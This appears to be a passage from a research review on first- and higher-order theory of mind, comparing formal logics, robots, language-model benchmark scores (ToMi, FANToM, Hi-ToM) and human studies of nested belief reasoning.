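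### Drawing the chocolate story as arrows

The game-playing agents predict moves, but they cannot represent who saw what. Dynamic epistemic logic can represent this by listing possible situations, recording which ones each person considers possible, and specifying how events change both. *Seeing is believing* (Bolander, 2018) uses it to formalise the Sally-Anne task and the second-order chocolate story.

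A simplified version of the chocolate story needs three situations. Each person has an arrow from every situation to the one they would believe they were in. As before, Ayla moves the chocolate from the drawer to the toy box without noticing that Murat is watching.

| Situation | What happened | Where the chocolate is | Murat's arrow leads to | Ayla's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | Ayla moved it and Murat watched | Toy box | 1 | 2 |
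| 2 | Ayla moved it and Murat did not watch | Toy box | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Nobody moved it | Drawer | 3 | 3 |

Murat's arrow from situation 1 leads back to 1, so he thinks the chocolate is in the toy box. Ayla's arrow leads from 1 to 2, and Murat's leads from 2 to 3, so Ayla thinks Murat thinks it is in the drawer. Answering a zero-order question requires following no arrows, a first-order question one, and a second-order question two.

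The table already includes the first-order task. If Murat had missed the move, situation 2 would be the actual one, and his arrow would lead from there to the drawer, just as Sally's would lead to her basket. The second-order story adds situation 1, in which the chocolate is in the same place as in situation 2 but Murat knows where it is.

An agent who is unsure what is true has arrows to several situations and believes only what holds in all of them. An event then creates a new set of situations by combining each old one with each way the event could have gone. An agent can tell two new situations apart if it could tell apart either the old situations or the two versions of the event. Bolander illustrates this with three agents and a door. The first two do not know whether it is locked, and the third does. The first agent tries to open it, and the others cannot tell whether it worked. Afterwards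 the first and third agents know whether the door was locked, and the second is still unsure.

Anyone who draws the arrows by hand has to understand the story first, so little of the reasoning would be done with the logic. Bolander therefore wanted each event in a story to be straightforward to translate, and he used facts about who can see whom to determine what each person learns from the event. He also wanted the method to work at any order.

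Verbrugge points out that the logic assumes agents who know every logical truth, whereas both children and adults have difficulty with second-order reasoning in games. *Predictive Theory of Mind Models Based on Public Announcement Logic* therefore proposes a logic that limits how deeply each person can nest beliefs, and uses it to estimate how many participants in an earlier experiment reasoned at each level. *Towards a Logical Formalisation of Theory of Mind* also questions whether the idealised logic describes real people, and models false-belief tasks with a different logic meant to fit the findings of cognitive science.

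### A robot that watches people

*Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes a humanoid robot built for theory-of-mind reasoning. Neural networks turn its sensor data into descriptions of actions. The robot then uses the logic to update its model of what each person knows and believes, including beliefs about other people's beliefs.

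The robot passed a range of false-belief tasks involving people. Dissing and Bolander also showed that it could offer people relevant information without being asked, in situations where a system that did not track beliefs would fail. For example, if someone did not see an object being moved, a robot that tracks beliefs can tell them where it is now.

Passing these tasks is evidence that the robot can recognise events well enough for the logic to work. Its designers supplied the rules for how beliefs depend on seeing, so passing is not evidence that the robot discovered this connection. The rules also cover second-order questions from the start, so the robot's ability to answer them could not have come from first-order experience.

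### Predicting behaviour without built-in rules

In their 2018 paper *Machine Theory of Mind*, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a neural network on examples of simulated agents' behaviour to predict how the agents would move around a small grid. The network had no built-in rule about what agents believe.

In the network's first-order false-belief test, an agent had to reach a marker before going to the object it wanted. When the agent reached the marker, the objects sometimes changed places. If the agent couldn't see the change, it still headed for the object's old position, as the network predicted. But the network might have learned only a rule about behaviour, such as that agents ignore changes beyond a certain distance. Bennett raised a similar concern about animals.

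Later researchers trained agents to predict beliefs while acting in a shared environment. In 2023, Ini Oguntola and colleagues proposed rewarding agents for predicting what other agents believed. They called this second-order belief prediction, but it is first-order by the count used here because each agent was predicting only what another agent believed. Other researchers used stories and conversations instead of grids, and wrote the false-belief tests now used on language models.

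### Giving a language model beliefs in words

A designer can also give a language model a character to play and describe that character's beliefs in a sentence. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) tried this in November 2024 with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used Concordia, a program in which language models play the characters and narrate what happens.

Lombardi and Lenci created 200 simulations in which the model had to choose a listener's action from four options. Some involved irony or indirect threats. In one simulation, a character asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If the speaker does not know this, the question is probably a request, and the listener should explain the problem. If the listener knows that the speaker knows, the speaker may be asking whether the window can still be opened.

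In three of the five versions, the model received only facts and the character's own beliefs. In the other two, it also received statements such as "Mark knows that Kyle knows that the window is broken". Accuracy was low throughout, and Lombardi and Lenci found no significant difference between what they called first-order and second-order tasks.

This is weak evidence about first- and second-order theory of mind. Mark has to attribute only one piece of knowledge to Kyle, so the task is first-order for him and second-order only for the model reading about him. The model could also have chosen the wrong action because it misinterpreted irony or an indirect request. Much stronger models have since appeared.

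Negotiation can show more precisely where such an agent goes wrong. *Mind or Message?* (2026) describes a test in which language models bargain with each other. The test includes a list of every deal that neither side could improve on without hurting the other, which makes it possible to measure how much value the negotiators miss. Each model also answers questions about its partner under changed circumstances, so that a poor deal can be linked to a particular mistake about the partner.

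### Choosing how far to reason

In the chocolate story, the child learns which two minds to consider from the question "Where does Ayla think Murat will look?", but someone negotiating a price gets no such instruction. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that theory of mind requires first deciding whether to consider other minds and how deeply, then reasoning correctly at that depth. They think tests of language models have concentrated on the second step.

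To support this, they took questions from two false-belief benchmarks and asked models to identify the order of reasoning each one required. GPT-3.5 did poorly, GPT-4o-mini did well and GPT-4o was almost perfect, although the models did worse on the belief questions themselves. Recognising the order was therefore not the main difficulty on these benchmarks. But the wording of the questions makes the order fairly obvious, so the result does not show how well a model would choose the order for itself.

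Someone who reasons too shallowly can miss a deception, while someone who reasons too deeply may suspect a cooperative partner of plotting. A tester who sees only a wrong answer can't distinguish either mistake from faulty reasoning at the right depth. Wagner and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in interactions where the appropriate depth varies.

De Weerd and colleagues' agents calculate a prediction at each available order, then weight each prediction by their confidence in it when choosing their next move. Arslan and colleagues similarly distinguished being able to reason at an order from choosing to use it when they attributed five-year-olds' failures on second-order tasks to habit. A machine could likewise fail a second-order task only because it chose the wrong order.

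### One procedure for both levels

The game players cannot reason at the second order without the first-order part. To predict Ben's move at the second order, Ada runs the calculation that a first-order player uses to choose a move, with the roles reversed. In dynamic epistemic logic, answering a second-order question means repeating the step that answers a first-order one.

This weakens Braüner and colleagues' argument for the conceptual-change hypothesis, which rests on the additional rule in their second-order proof. The arrows give the same answer without a new rule for reading them, though the story needs an additional situation. The choice of logic therefore partly determines whether the second level seems to need a new principle or just more to keep track of, and we can't tell from either logic which of these a child has to learn.

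Using the same procedure at each order does not guarantee that skill at one order transfers to the next. A first-order Ada could play a million games and become very good at predicting Ben, but she would never become a second-order player, because she has nowhere to store what Ben thinks she expects of him. Her designers would have to add b2, and she could then immediately use it with her existing way of choosing moves. Children and trained networks might also reuse first-order reasoning, or they might learn each level separately, but we cannot learn which from agents designed to reuse it.

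## How language models score at each order

Researchers have to judge language models by their answers, as psychologists judge children, because nobody designed the models to reason about beliefs at a chosen order. A child will sit through only a handful of stories, but researchers can test a model on thousands of computer-generated ones.

### From one story to thousands

Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, tested small neural networks on simple written versions of the children's stories. Le and colleagues (2019) introduced ToMi, which has more varied stories and became a standard test. A program builds each story from a few sentence templates, filling in names, objects and containers. A short example is: "Sally and Anne are in the kitchen. The celery is in the basket. Anne leaves the kitchen. Sally moves the celery to the box." The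 belief questions below use the wording in *TimeToM* (2024), which uses ToMi to test a way of raising models' scores.

| Question | Order | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the celery really? | Zero | Box |
| Where will Sally look for the celery? | First | Box |
| Where will Anne look for the celery? | First | Basket |
| Where does Sally believe Anne will look for the celery? | Second | Basket |
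| Where does Anne believe Sally will look for the celery? | Second | Basket |

A program can work out the answers by tracking who is in the room at each step, but some answers in ToMi's answer key were wrong. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) corrected some of the second-order answers. It also added sentences giving the containers' locations, because some stories left these unclear, so a model could fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs.

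Two test sets are harder. In Kim, Sclar and colleagues' *FANToM* (2023), several people make small talk and one of them misses part of it, for example by leaving and coming back. The questions cover what that person believes about the part they missed, and who in the group knows about it. Wu and colleagues' *HI-TOM* (2023), usually written Hi-ToM, has questions up to the fourth order. One of its third-order questions is "Where does Anne think that Sally thinks that Isabella searches for the milk?" According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), the characters also deceive each other, in public and in private, and each question has 15 possible answers, so guessing scores about 7 per cent.

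### Where models stand on these tests

The best models answer nearly all ToMi questions correctly in English. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) translated samples of ToMi, FANToM and a negotiation test into Chinese, German, French and Japanese, and tested ten models on all five language versions. On the English ToMi stories, four of the ten scored above 93 per cent at both orders with at least one kind of prompt. Qwen 3, when told to reason step by step, correctly answered every first-order question and 99.6 per cent of the second-order ones.

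Some of the models' performance may come from memorized test material. When Chan and colleagues asked models to complete passages from the original test sets, GPT-4o produced text matching ToMi in 36 of 100 English trials and DeepSeek R1 in 30. Neither model reproduced anything from FANToM.

Models have further to go on FANToM. Its strictest score gives credit for a set of questions only if the model answers all of them correctly. In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, scored 12 per cent. In a 2026 rerun on a fifth of the question sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. People score about 88 per cent. The rerun used a language model to mark the answers, so the comparison with 2023 is approximate. Flaws in the test may also explain a few of the remaining errors. For example, in one conversation Collin greets Nina as Elena, and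 the official answer about what he thinks Nina knows doesn't account for this.

The effect of order is clearest on Hi-ToM. The first three rows below come from *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), and the last comes from *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025).

| Model | Zero-order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 100% | 91% | 73% | 63% | 47% |
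| DeepSeek R1 | 99% | 76% | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98% | 65% | 60% | 63% | 61% |
| A small model before extra training | – | 66% | 48% | 29% | 34% |

Newer models can do much better with help. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) tested models with an added procedure that reconstructs the characters' perspectives one inside another. With it, GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 answered all 400 questions in a sample of Hi-ToM correctly, and two other models got at least 98.5 per cent. The procedure organises the reasoning for the model, so these scores do not measure how well the same models would do alone.

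### Better at the second order than the first

All four models in the table do worse on second-order questions than on first-order ones, as children do. But Le and colleagues found the opposite with ToMi in 2019, and Kim and colleagues found it again with FANToM. Chan and colleagues report that most of their models, too, did better at the second order on the FANToM questions. These are some of their English results, without step-by-step prompting:

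| Model | FANToM, first-order | FANToM, second-order | ToMi, first-order | ToMi, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 73% | 81% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 61% | 96% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 (235B) | 59% | 73% | 70% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 53% | 71% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 37% | 60% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 8% | 50% | 41% |

Ten models in five languages give 50 such comparisons for each test. The second-order score was higher in 42 of them on FANToM and 29 on ToMi. The second-order advantage also depends on the model. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on a modified version of ToMi and found that it did well on simple comprehension questions, worse on first-order questions and worse again on second-order ones. GPT-3.5 is also one of the models that did worse at the second order in Chan and colleagues' English results.

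One possible explanation is the answer format. A model that guesses between two containers will be right half the time, while one that guesses among Hi-ToM's 15 answers will be right about one time in 15, so weak reasoning is easier to see on Hi-ToM. But Chan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions at both orders, so the format does not explain why models scored higher at the second order.

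Coinciding answers are a better explanation, at least for stories about moved objects. Take two versions of the story about Murat's chocolate, one in which he misses the move and one in which he secretly watches it through the window:

| | Where will Murat look? | Where does Ayla think Murat will look? |
|---|---|---|
| Murat misses the move | Drawer | Drawer |
| Murat watches through the window | Toy box | Drawer |

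A model that doesn't use the detail about the window cannot distinguish these stories. It can answer every second-order question correctly with "the drawer", but it will get only half of the first-order questions right. Nematzadeh and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern. Their networks often succeeded on second-order questions, while their median accuracy on first-order questions about these two kinds of story was around 50 per cent. The second-order question was easier because it could be answered correctly without the detail about the window. The celery story has the same weakness, since both of its second-order answers are "the basket" while its first-order answers differ.

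Kim and colleagues also considered how many characters a question involves. Cyclic second-order questions lead back to the first character, while acyclic ones bring in someone else. Models did better on the cyclic questions, and step-by-step prompting helped more with the acyclic ones, which suggests that keeping track of extra people was part of the difficulty. In Chan and colleagues' English results, however, models did better on the acyclic questions in 12 of 20 comparisons. The number of people also cannot explain why models do worse on first-order questions, since these involve no more people than second-order ones.

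Results from translated tests suggest that wording matters a great deal. On the ToMi stories in German, DeepSeek R1 scored 95 per cent at the first order and 98 at the second. In Japanese, it scored 37 and 96. A model that can nearly always work out where one character thinks another will look should also be able to work out where a character will look. The low score was probably due to something about the Japanese first-order questions, either the translation or the way Japanese expresses them.

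In two newer tests, models did no better at the second order than at the first. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models have to plan actions that give someone a particular belief. Older models did worse when the goal was a second-order belief, while both orders seemed equally difficult for newer ones. In *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), where each layer of belief depends on a different event in the story, GPT-6 Sol scored 92 per cent at the first order and 62 per cent at the second.

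### GPT-4 and 29,259 adults

Most of these test sets were written by computers or with their help, and few have been tried on large numbers of people. Street and colleagues instead wrote seven stories by hand, on subjects such as rivalry at work, infidelity and a surprise. Each story is about 200 words long and has three to five characters. It comes with ten true-or-false statements about what the characters think or feel, two at each order, and ten of matching length about facts in the story.

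The researchers recruited 29,259 adults in the UK whose first language was English. Each person read one story twice and judged one statement, so nobody could improve with practice. Whether people could still see the story while answering made no significant difference. The researchers gave the same statements to five language models and took the more probable of "true" and "false" as each model's answer.

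The table shows results for people and the two best models. Orders are numbered as in the rest of this report, one lower than in the paper. The first row is calculated from the overall scores.

| Order | Adults | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Third | 82% | 73% | 79% |
| Fourth | 98% | 82% | 77% |
| Fifth | 82% | 93% | 71% |

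The other three models did little or no better than guessing. LaMDA answered "true" to everything, and the answers of GPT-3.5 and PaLM changed depending on whether the question mentioned "true" or "false" first.

At the highest order, the fifth in this count, GPT-4 gave 52 correct answers out of 56 and adults gave 46. Street and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 outperformed adults there, but their test found no significant difference. The 56 answers come from only 14 statements, each asked in four ways. Adults and GPT-4 differed significantly only at the fourth order, where adults did better.

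The small number of statements could also explain why people did worse at the third order than at the fourth, since two or three confusing third-order statements would be enough to produce this result. Street and colleagues looked for anything unusual about the third-order statements and found nothing. They suggest that a different mental process may take over at the fourth order, and that GPT-4 may have learned the same pattern from human writing.

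The researchers also based "adult performance" on the majority's answer to each statement. If only 60 per cent of people had judged each statement correctly, humans would still have scored 100 per cent. GPT-4 therefore matched the combined judgement of many adults, which is harder than matching a typical adult.

People scored 98 per cent on the factual statements and 90 per cent on those about mental states, and GPT-4 scored 94 and 89 per cent, so sentence length was not the only difficulty. But GPT-4 made hardly any mistakes at the second order, and a test this easy at the lower orders is little help in judging whether first-order performance predicts second-order performance.

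### Children aged seven to ten

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, Van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models with Dutch and international schoolchildren. Thirty-seven children aged seven or eight did the Sally-Anne task and a version of the ice-cream story. Thirty-six aged nine or ten heard longer stories and answered questions about several layers of belief.

Most of the larger models scored higher than the children on the first-order Sally-Anne task, but only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did so on the second-order ice-cream story. To test whether the models had memorized these stories, the researchers wrote two more versions of each, one with new names and objects and one with a completely new plot. On the second-order story with a new plot, even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored well below the children. On the longer, previously unpublished stories for older children, GPT-4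 scored above the children at every order except the first.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the children averaged only 0.45 on the Sally-Anne task and 0.23 on the ice-cream story, although most children pass both kinds of task by seven. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, gives two reasons for the low scores. The children had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers, and two-thirds of the marks were for explaining the answer. Both conditions favor a model trained on text, so outscoring the children does not mean that the model understood beliefs better than a seven-year-old.

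### What a small change can break

The drop on new plots is part of a wider argument about what it means when a model passes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews the main exchange. Michal Kosinski tested models on 40 new false-belief tasks, written by an assistant who did not know what he was trying to show. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Because the tasks were new, the model could not have memorised the answers.

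Tomer Ullman replied by changing such tasks slightly. In one, which resembled the crayon-box task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person believed the bag held chocolate. He concluded that models probably do not have theory of mind.

Pi and colleagues examined the errors on Ullman's versions and found that many had little to do with beliefs. The model had failed to infer that someone looking at a transparent bag can see what is in it. When the prompt stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared. Bloom and German likewise argued that children can fail for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. But explaining the model's errors this way does not show that its success on the standard task reflects an understanding of beliefs.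 If a model answers "chocolate" whether or not the person can see the popcorn, its right answer to the standard task may come from familiarity with the plot.

A fairer test would include matching true-belief stories from the start and use models whose training can be inspected. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. They used 12 first-order stories in 16 versions each, varying whether the main character sees the object move, which place the story mentions first and last, and how the final sentence is worded. Fourteen of the models reliably changed their answers according to what the character had seen. The best model was right 74.5 per cent of the time and the average model 56.4 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. These models are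 much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results are a poor guide to what the best models can do.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same stories to 17 open-weight models and separated the true-belief versions from the false-belief ones. Larger models did better when the character was wrong and worse when the character was right. Much of this depended on the word "thinks". These are the results for one model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), before any training to follow instructions:

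| | "John goes to get the book from the…" | "John thinks the book is in the…" |
|---|---|---|
| John missed the move | 54% correct | 94% correct |
| John watched the move | 90% correct | 19% correct |

The word "thinks" seems to make this model predict that John is mistaken, whatever he saw, so someone who tested it only with false beliefs and that word would conclude that it had mastered the task. People rarely say "John thinks it's in the box" when they know that it is, so a model can learn from ordinary text that "thinks" often introduces an error. Trott and colleagues found that adults show the same tendency, about as strongly as the average model. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür explained young children's wrong answers to true-belief questions in a similar way.

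This effect may also account for some of the second-order advantage. ToMi's first-order questions ask where Anne "will look", while its second-order questions ask where Sally "believes" Anne will look. If "believes" works like "thinks", the second-order wording will push a model towards the out-of-date location, which is often the right answer. FANToM's second-order questions also add a layer of belief to its first-order ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did not test second-order questions, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, the advantage should disappear or reverse in stories where everyone knows the truth.

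It is less clear whether models that reason before answering avoid these problems. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that reasoning makes models more robust. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that open models trained to reason did better overall but were misled more by the wording. However, they measured the probability the models assigned to each location as the next word, so the models had no chance to reason first. Both findings may therefore be right.

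### Answering questions and adapting to a partner

Matthew Riemer and colleagues made the more basic criticism in 2025 that even a model that always predicts correctly what someone will do may not change its own behaviour to suit that person. A story test cannot detect this because the model's answers don't affect the characters.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of several programs, which reasoned at order zero, one or two, much like De Weerd's agents. The models chose between meaningless letters because they tend to favour certain moves when they recognise the game.

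GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents, and it did better as the opponents became more sophisticated. People did slightly worse against the more sophisticated opponents, and DeepSeek's chat model did much worse. The researchers estimated that GPT-5 usually reasoned one order above its opponent, whichever opponent it faced. People clearly did so only against the simplest one.

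This is good evidence that at least one model can adapt to a partner, which answers part of Riemer's objection. But people had three seconds to make each choice, while GPT-5 could work through the history of the game first. Also, players who were more often one step ahead did not score significantly higher, so the estimated orders may not fully explain who won. Other models needed prompting. In a second game, an employee decides whether to shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 earned far less than people until the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. It then did about as well as people did. The model could evidently make useful predictions but didn't make them until told to, much like the five-year-olds in Arslan and colleagues' account.

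### What scores across models can predict

In Chan and colleagues' study of ten models, those with higher first-order scores also tended to have higher second-order scores, as expected if the two levels are connected. In English, without step-by-step prompting, the correlation between the two scores was about 0.94 on FANToM and 0.97 on ToMi. The highest correlation that Osterhaus and colleagues found between children's scores at different ages was 0.31.

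But the ten models differ far more than children of the same age do, ranging from small models with about seven billion parameters to some of the best available at the time. Larger models are better at following long passages, keeping names apart and interpreting complicated sentences, all of which help at both orders. Trott and colleagues found that accuracy on first-order stories rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. A similar rise at the second order would produce a strong correlation between the two scores even if skill at one order contributed nothing to the other.

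One can try to control for general ability in models, as for age in children. Chan and colleagues also asked factual questions about the FANToM conversations, which test comprehension without beliefs. Holding these scores constant lowers the correlation only from 0.94 to about 0.88, so simple comprehension is not the whole explanation. But the factual scores all lie between 82 and 95 per cent, too narrow a range to separate the models well, and they do not measure the ability to reason through several steps. Ten models are also a small sample, and they are not independent, since some come from the same company and they probably share much of their training text. If that text includes many false-belief stories, it could raise both first-order and second-order scores.

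Models can also rank differently at different orders. On Hi-ToM, o3 did best at the first order, followed by DeepSeek R1 and then DeepSeek V3, but at the fourth order V3 was well ahead of both. R1 is a version of V3 trained to reason at length, so this training seems to have helped with simple questions and hurt with complicated ones. On another test that *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* used, however, o3 averaged higher than R1 at both the first order (86 per cent against 80) and the second (78 against 70).

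Training can improve a model's scores on higher-order questions while lowering them on simpler ones. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* describes a small model trained only on Hi-ToM's third-order questions. Its score rose from 29 to 70 per cent on new third-order questions and from 34 to 73 per cent on fourth-order ones, but fell on the simplest questions. It would be very surprising to find a child who could follow three nested beliefs but had trouble with one. A model's high score at one order is a safe guide to its score at another only if its training favoured neither.

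## Whether nested questions require nested reasoning

As the coin story showed, a right answer to a second-order question is evidence of second-order reasoning only if simpler reasoning would give a wrong one. Many of the questions researchers have asked adults and language models do not meet this condition, and both adults and models do much worse on questions that do.

### How many nested beliefs adults can follow

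Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall published the best-known estimate of how many nested mental states people can follow in 1998. They gave 77 students stories about social situations, then asked them to choose which of two statements about what the characters knew, thought or wanted fitted the story. Accuracy fell from 85 per cent with four nested mental states to below 50 per cent with five, while the students still got more than 90 per cent of the factual questions right. Psychologists often call this a limit of five orders because they also count the participant's own state of mind, as van Duijn explains in *The lazy mindreader* (2016).

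Tossing a coin would score about 50 per cent on a choice between two statements, so a lower score may mean that something was wrong with the questions. O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015), in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, examined 50 questions about mental states from a later version of the test. Thirteen were too easy because they only looked deeply nested. In one supposedly fourth-order statement, Simon imagined that Betty wanted to marry Edward, that Edward wanted to marry Susan, and that Jim would have liked to marry her too. These are three separate second-order thoughts. Another seven questions were impossible to answer from the information in the stories.

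O'Grady and colleagues wrote four new stories, each building up to seven nested mental states, and showed them on film to 66 students in Edinburgh. For each question, the students chose which of two short films was consistent with the story. They were right about 90 per cent of the time, and their accuracy did not clearly decline from the first order to the seventh, although they were less confident at higher orders.

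In one fourth-order question, students had to choose whether Stephen knew or did not know that Elaine knew that Bernard felt she did not know him well enough to date him. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Does reading words help you to read minds?*, point out that both options say the same thing about Elaine and Bernard, so a student can take that part for granted and just try to remember whether Stephen was unaware of something about Elaine. O'Grady and colleagues had thought that students would need to understand the whole statement to choose correctly.

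To test how much this mattered, Jones and colleagues gave written versions of the stories to 117 students in California. Some chose between two statements as before, while others judged whether a single statement was true. Accuracy was 85 per cent with two statements and 81 per cent with one. Both groups did better than chance at all seven orders, though accuracy fell somewhat as the order rose. The students therefore did not depend much on comparing the options. But they could still have answered from part of a statement, since someone who remembers that Stephen did not know something can often judge a longer sentence about what Megan knows about Stephen.

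Jones and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, by checking which of the two statements it assigned a higher probability after reading the story. It got 86 per cent right on the first four orders, close to the students' 87 per cent. From the fifth order on, it did no better than chance, even though it could follow seven steps that didn't involve thoughts, such as who owned what. The figures for single orders are rough, because the model answered only 16 questions at each order.

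GPT-3's score helps in judging the test, even though the model is now far behind the best ones, because the later GPT-3.5 often failed much simpler first-order stories. If GPT-3 could match adults on fourth-order questions, those questions probably did not require much fourth-order reasoning.

### Stories that catch partial answers

In *Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) examined a true-or-false statement that Oesch and Dunbar had written to test nine orders. Someone who loses track of the chain of beliefs might consider only its first few layers, or only its last few. Of the 16 such partial chains, 14 lead to the answer "false", which is also the right answer to the whole statement. Wilson and colleagues found similar problems in more than half of the questions from Oesch and Dunbar and from O'Grady and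 colleagues, whose stories Jones and colleagues had reused.

They then wrote two stories in which most partial chains lead to a wrong answer. In one, Peter leaves his drawing in a box in the garden while his family watches, and goes indoors. His sister Mary hides it behind a bush as a trick. The wind then blows it under the car, which the adults see but Mary does not. After Mum goes inside, Dad tells Mary to put the drawing in the kitchen, and Gran later suggests Mum's study. Mary instead puts it in the living room with Peter's help. Once she has gone, Peter hides it in his bedroom. The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is.

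| Part of the question that a person follows | Answer |
|---|---|
| Peter thinks | Bedroom |
| Peter thinks Mary thinks | Living room |
| Gran thinks | Study |
| Dad thinks Gran thinks | Kitchen |
| Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | Under the car |
| Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | Behind the bush |
| All five layers | Box |

Two partial chains still give the right answer, because a person who starts with Peter and stops at Mum or Dad will also say "the box". Participants could reread the story while answering. They chose among seven answers, so guessing would score about 14 per cent.

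| Fifth-order questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Older stories, first study | 80% |
| New stories, first study | 17% |
| New stories, second study | 15% |
| New stories, second study, with incentives and help | 45% |

The same 66 adults answered both kinds of question in the first study, so the difference between 80 and 17 per cent cannot come from testing different people. Some of it may come from the new stories being harder in other ways. They have five characters instead of four, and one is 50 per cent longer than the older stories. But the garden story is about as long as the older ones, and adults did badly on it too.

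In the second study, 30 of the 60 adults could earn £10 by answering everything correctly. The researchers encouraged them to take their time and use pen and paper, and led them up to the final question one layer at a time, starting with where Gran thinks the drawing is. These adults scored 45 per cent, so the questions are answerable. It is unclear which kind of help made the difference, although a $4 bonus alone had no clear effect in the first study.

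Even with this help, most participants answered correctly on both stories only at the first and second orders. Second-order scores were also lower than one would expect of adults, given that many six-year-olds pass second-order tasks. Wilson and colleagues blame the number of characters and places that a fifth-order question needs. They give a formula for how many combinations of beliefs are possible:

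combinations = AL × (AL − L)^(R − 1)

The number of possible combinations grows with the number of people, the number of places and the order of the question. With two people and two tins, there are 8 combinations at the second order. With the garden story's five people and seven places, there are 980 at the second order and more than 21 million at the fifth. Readers don't have to consider them all, because the story rules most of them out, but they have many more ways to go wrong. This fits the complexity hypothesis, because these adults already understood that beliefs can be about beliefs and still had trouble with second-order questions in a complicated story.

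The older tests may still measure something useful, since people who do well on them tend to have larger social networks. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this could reflect how willing people are to think hard about social situations, and that people may often get by in everyday life with partial chains. Apperly repeats the criticism in *What makes social abilities sophisticated?* (2025), a reply to Dunbar, who still explains human social skills by high levels of nesting. Apperly co-wrote the 2023 study, so his judgment is not independent of it, but the results support him. Adults can sometimes follow five nested beliefs, but there is little evidence that they do so easily.

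### Counting the events behind a question

Wilson and colleagues had to find the partial chains in each question by hand. *Beyond Belief Nesting* offers a more systematic check, which a researcher can make before anyone answers the question. The researcher compares the number of beliefs in the question's wording with the number of separate events that determine them.

1. Divide the question into beginnings of increasing length. "Where does Ada think Ben thinks the coin is?" gives "what Ada thinks" and "what Ada thinks Ben thinks".
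2. For each beginning, find the latest event in the story that settles it. The event that settles what Ada thinks is the last one that changed her own belief. The event that settles what Ada thinks Ben thinks is the last one from which she believes he learned where the coin was.
3. Count the different events.

The result is the effective order, r:

r = |{s_1, …, s_k}|

The number of nested beliefs in the wording is k. The event that settles the outermost belief is s_1, the event that settles the first two layers together is s_2, and so on up to s_k. The vertical bars mean "the number of different items in". The value of r is 1 if one event settles every layer, and k if each layer needs its own event, in which case the question has full effective order.

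In event 1 of the coin story, Ben puts the coin in the blue tin while Ada watches. In event 2, Ada moves it to the red tin.

| What Ben does | What Ada thinks | What Ada thinks Ben thinks | r | Right answer | Where Ben really thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and openly watches the move | Event 2 | Event 2 | 1 | Red tin | Red tin |
| Leaves before the move | Event 2 | Event 1 | 2 | Blue tin | Blue tin |
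| Leaves, then looks in without Ada noticing | Event 2 | Event 1 | 2 | Blue tin | Red tin |

If Ben stays, the two events are the same, so r is 1 and reporting where the coin is gives the right answer. If he leaves, r is 2, but until he looks in, working out what he thinks is still enough to answer correctly. The researchers acknowledge that full effective order therefore does not rule out every shortcut. A test also needs to check whether a simpler question has the same answer.

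In the garden story, by contrast, the fifth-order question has an effective order of only three, because Peter leaving the drawing in the box settles the last three layers at once. Most adults still failed it, so a low effective order does not make a question easy.

The researchers applied their measure to the highest-order questions in ToMi, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, a newer set of computer-generated stories.

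| Test set | Order in the wording | Questions | Average r | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

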